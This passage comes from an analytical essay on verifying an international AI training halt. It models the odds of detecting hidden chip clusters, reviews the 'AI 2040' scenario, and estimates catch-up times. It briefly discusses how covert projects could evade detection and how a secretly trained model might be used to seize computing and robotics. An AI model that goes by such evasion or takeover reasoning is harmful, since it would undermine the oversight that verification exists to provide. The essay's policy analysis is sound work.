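| Half of projects careful, half careless | 57% | 10% |
| Fully correlated | 30% | 15% |

In the middle case, 95% of the projects the search misses have careful owners. A second search with the same four methods would find a missed project only about 22% of the time, even if the owner's carefulness were the only link between the results of the two searches. The verifier would do better to add a different kind of evidence than to repeat the search.

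The most useful method to add is one that the host government can't easily weaken, such as satellite observation, checks of foreign chipmakers' records, or interviews with people who have left the country. Two such methods may be more useful than four that all require that government's cooperation.

### How much each month adds

A hidden project also has to avoid detection for as long as it exists. If the verifier has a constant chance m of finding it each month, the chance that it is still hidden after t months is

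(1 − m)^t

If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a hidden project each month, 53% of projects would still be hidden after six months and 8% after two years. Projects can also be found before training starts. If a project spends a year buying chips and preparing a site, then six months training, it is exposed for 18 months, and only 15% of such projects would finish without being found. To find 90% of projects within six months, the verifier would need a 32% chance each month, and to find 90% within two years, it would need 9%.

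A detection also has to come early enough to be useful. If the verifier needs two months to confirm a suspicion, arrange an inspection and get the cluster switched off, it must detect a six-month run within the first four months to prevent the model from being finished. Under those conditions, 66% of projects would get through. The IAEA sets timeliness goals for nuclear material for a similar reason.

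The monthly chance of detection is unlikely to be the same for every project. If half of all projects face an 18% chance each month and the other half 2%, the average in the first month is 10%. After six months, 60% would still be hidden, not much more than if every project faced a 10% chance. After two years, 31% would still be hidden instead of 8%. A long period without detections is therefore weaker evidence than a constant monthly rate would suggest, because the projects still hidden are mostly hard to find.

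A hidden project is more likely to be detected in its early months, because construction, deliveries and contractors can expose it. Once finished, a cluster may run for a long time without producing much new evidence. But a government that expects a halt could do most of the building before the agreement begins, when nobody has the right to inspect. The verifier would then have to find traces of the early work in archived images, old invoices and the memories of people who have since left the project.

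### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

The analysis behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes an early start of this kind. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, and AI companies then continue under close monitoring. AI Futures Project recommends the deal and predicts the effects that would follow from it.

The analysis assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces its side competently too. China could then acquire 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80% interval. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the percentages correspond to these amounts:

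| | H100e | Share of the world's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate, before accounting for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

Even the low end, 500,000 H100e, is twice the largest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten rated. In 180 days, it could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times the estimate for Grok 4. At 0.5 to 0.8 kW per H100e, it would draw 250 to 400 MW. That would be very hard to hide unless the project used many smaller sites, so the scenario's prediction that someone would probably find it is reasonable.

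The scenario may be optimistic about how small a share of the world's chips goes missing. The smuggling Epoch AI estimated came to about 3% of the world's computing power, although it took place over several years and the chips probably went to many buyers. The scenario depends on the United States keeping the leak to a much smaller share of a much larger stock.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes the hidden share slightly differently. He wrote that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly in giant data centers and the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, close to the high end of the interval. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but says his article gives only his own opinions.

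Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that owners could declare. They think the initial verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. But owners may not declare all the chips they could, and the remaining 1% of computing contains the difficult cases.

### How quickly a hidden project would progress

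In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times the hidden project's computing. The deal also slows research on better algorithms and lets monitored computing grow instead. AI Futures Project chose this approach partly because algorithms can leak to a hidden project, while chips are much harder to pass on.

Alexander reports the resulting estimate as somewhere over a decade before a hidden project could set off rapid self-improvement and gain a decisive advantage. A much simpler calculation shows what this depends on. If the hidden cluster stays the same size and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the time it needs to match what the open projects can do at the start is

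years = ln(open computing / hidden computing) / ln a

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 500,000 hidden H100e | 3 million hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |

The hidden cluster could plausibly take more than a decade to reach the open projects' starting point if the deal slows algorithmic progress to about 1.5 times a year, a figure chosen for illustration. At the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, it would take about five years. By then the open projects would have moved further ahead, so the hidden project might not gain any advantage.

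Chips also wear out. Critics of the analysis suggest that most of them fail after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 54,000 in ten years, and the project would get about 2.2 million chip-years instead of the 5 million it would get if none failed. If only a tenth failed each year, about 174,000 would be left. Wear is therefore a good reason to doubt that a hidden project could succeed if it needed a decade, but it would hardly affect one that finished in six months.

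The scenario predicts that by 2040 governments could be very confident that no hidden project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and methods for verifying AI work without revealing its contents. Even without these tools, it considers detection of a project of that size very likely, though less certain. The most reassuring part of the case therefore depends on technology that nobody can yet rely on, and it applies more clearly to the end of the scenario than to its first months.

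One critic who worries less about hidden projects puts the chance that spies would discover one at over 70%. A verifier can't use that figure without knowing what period it covers. If a 70% chance were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 11% a year or 1% a month, and spies would have only about a 6% chance of finding the project during a six-month run.

### Whether the risk of discovery would deter cheating

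The optimistic argument is that neither power would try a secret training run. Governments that agreed to a measure as drastic as a halt would have done so because they feared AI. Each would see how serious the other was, and would expect spies to find a secret project and other states to bomb it. The risk of discovery would then deter most violations.

Skeptics reply that fear of AI affects where governments set the limit but doesn't remove the temptation to cross it. Two governments might agree that models above a certain level are too dangerous, yet each would still gain power over the other by secretly going a little further. More frightened governments would choose a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that one. Supporters of the optimistic view answer that states sometimes keep agreements out of honor, even when cheating would benefit them. A verifier can't measure honor, so it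 should treat this as a reason for hope but leave it out of its estimate of the probability of detection.

Deterrence also requires other states to recognize a violation. *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China each remain able to destroy the other's computing, much as each can already destroy the other with nuclear weapons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, points out that governments can detect missiles in the air with radar. No instrument gives an equally clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous. The review compares this to needing a panel of quarrelsome experts to agree on whether anyone had launched a missile.

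Evidence of a hidden cluster would often be less clear still. An unexplained 5 MW load or a missing shipment of chips has several innocent explanations, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can accept one of them. Under the earlier formula for deterrence, a penalty worth 43% of the gain from cheating is enough to deter a violation when the chance of being caught is 70%. If other states act on the evidence only half the time, the chance of being punished falls to 35%, and the penalty has to be nearly twice the gain.

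The same review objects that the scenario gives governments no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying each other's data centers. In one episode, a dispute over a new training method ends with the American president and Xi Jinping bargaining by phone. The team behind the scenario replied that it had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The gap is serious for a search for hidden clusters, but the parties could fix it by agreeing in advance what each side may demand in response to each kind of evidence.

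How strongly each side wants the deal may also matter. The review argues that China probably wouldn't accept such invasive monitoring, since it may not believe it is about to fall behind. The scenario also says that whoever is losing the race has more reason to want a deal. But that country might also have more reason to keep a hidden cluster in case the deal fails.

### Why a hidden cluster matters more when everyone else stops

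In the main scenario, a hidden project competes with open ones that keep growing. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would have a thousandth of the computing power used for open research in 2029, and a smaller share each year after. Rodriguez and Cox conclude that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up. A verifier can tolerate missing a cluster of this size as long as the open projects stay well ahead of it.

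If everyone stops, the best permitted model stops improving, while a hidden project can still improve. AI Futures Project also considers a plan like this, in which governments stop AI development for much longer. One version would dismantle the chip supply chain. One of the scenario's authors has acknowledged that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in the main scenario but might bring a great deal under the longer halt.

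The table uses the same simple model to estimate roughly how long algorithms would have to improve before a hidden training run could match the AI system produced by the largest run before a halt. It assumes that the largest run used 4 × 10^27 FLOP and that each hidden run lasts 180 days. The estimates do not include training time.

| Hidden cluster | Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
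|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 5 years | 1.7 years |

After that, the hidden project would be ahead of everyone complying. Longer runs would make this happen sooner, while chip failures and experiments would delay it. A halt on training that did not restrict algorithm research would therefore need a much lower detection limit after a few years than at the start.

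In a world with few AI chips and few robots, a hidden project that trained a better model would still need to build factories, computers and weapons before it could turn its technical lead into power over anyone else. Other states would probably notice the construction and could respond before it was finished.

Letting computing grow in monitored data centers makes a hidden cluster relatively weaker, but it might also leave the world more exposed, because someone with a secretly trained model could try to take over part of the existing computing and robotics. Even a small hidden cluster might then lead to control of a far larger one. If the agreement collapsed, companies could also quickly return the monitored chips to unrestricted research.

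Some participants in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement prefer a middle course, in which governments restrict the supply of computing and let algorithmic research continue more slowly. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would probably be easier to enforce than limits on research, because inspectors can count chips. But a hidden project could use every new algorithm that others published.

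How much it would gain is disputed. Another participant argues that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so a small cluster would benefit much less than a large one. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which most improvements that work at any size were modest. If the argument is right, the catch-up times in the last table are too short, especially for 10,000 H100e.

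The search would fail altogether if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power, because the American and Chinese governments could each do so without the other knowing. Keeping the discovery from the public would stop smaller groups from using it, but not the two governments that had it. Alexander makes a similar point about hardware. He thinks that once an ordinary university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work.
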